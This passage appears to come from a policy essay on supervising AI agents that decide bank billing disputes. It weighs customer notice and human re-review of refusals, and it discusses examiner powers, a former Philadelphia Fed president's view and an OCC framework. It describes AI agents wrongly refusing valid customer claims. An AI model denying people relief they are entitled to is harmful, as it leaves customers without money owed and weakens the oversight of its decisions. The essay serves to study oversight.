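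Defenders of the current approach can argue that federal law already requires banks to investigate billing errors, and that a lawsuit could cost the careless bank far more than $217,000. But the threat of a lawsuit depends on someone noticing the pattern, and most wrongly refused customers see only their own case. Defenders can also argue that uncertainty discourages recklessness, because no bank knows what an examiner will object to later. That uncertainty probably slows careful banks more than careless ones, however, because careful banks worry about what examiners will think.

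Customers can't inspect the agent or choose its safeguards, so they arguably should have some protection that doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. A rule could require banks to tell refused customers that an AI agent made the decision, and to have an employee decide the claim again on request. If a tenth of the 6,000 customers refused each month asked for this, the reviews would take about 50 hours a month at five minutes each. They would probably find more mistakes per hour than random checks, because people with valid claims have more reason to ask. Many customers would still miss the notice or give up, so the bank would also need to recheck some of the other refusals.

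### Could examiners use the tools they have?

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between silence and new rules. He writes in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure that banks' AI operates safely. An examiner could ask to see the dispute agent's permissions next week, while a new regulation would probably take a year or more. Examiners can also adapt their questions to each bank and change them when the technology changes.

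Harker's article appeared in September, before the OCC published its framework for examiners and before the new limits on formal criticism took effect. The framework makes his approach easier to follow because it gives OCC examiners a common set of topics. But the limits weaken it, because an examiner who finds that nobody rechecks the agent's refusals can usually only suggest that the bank start doing so. A supporter of Harker's approach could reply that banks often act on suggestions from examiners who will return the next year. A bank that wants a good rating is more likely to do this than one that is willing to argue with its examiners.

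Examinations could also be a first step towards better rules. MAS reviewed how major banks were using AI before it drafted its guidelines, so it had seen some of the practices it was writing about. US supervisors could do the same with agents at a dozen banks and publish what they found without naming the banks. The request for information they have promised would be less useful because banks would choose what to write, whereas an examiner can ask someone to submit a $501 refund and see what the agent does.
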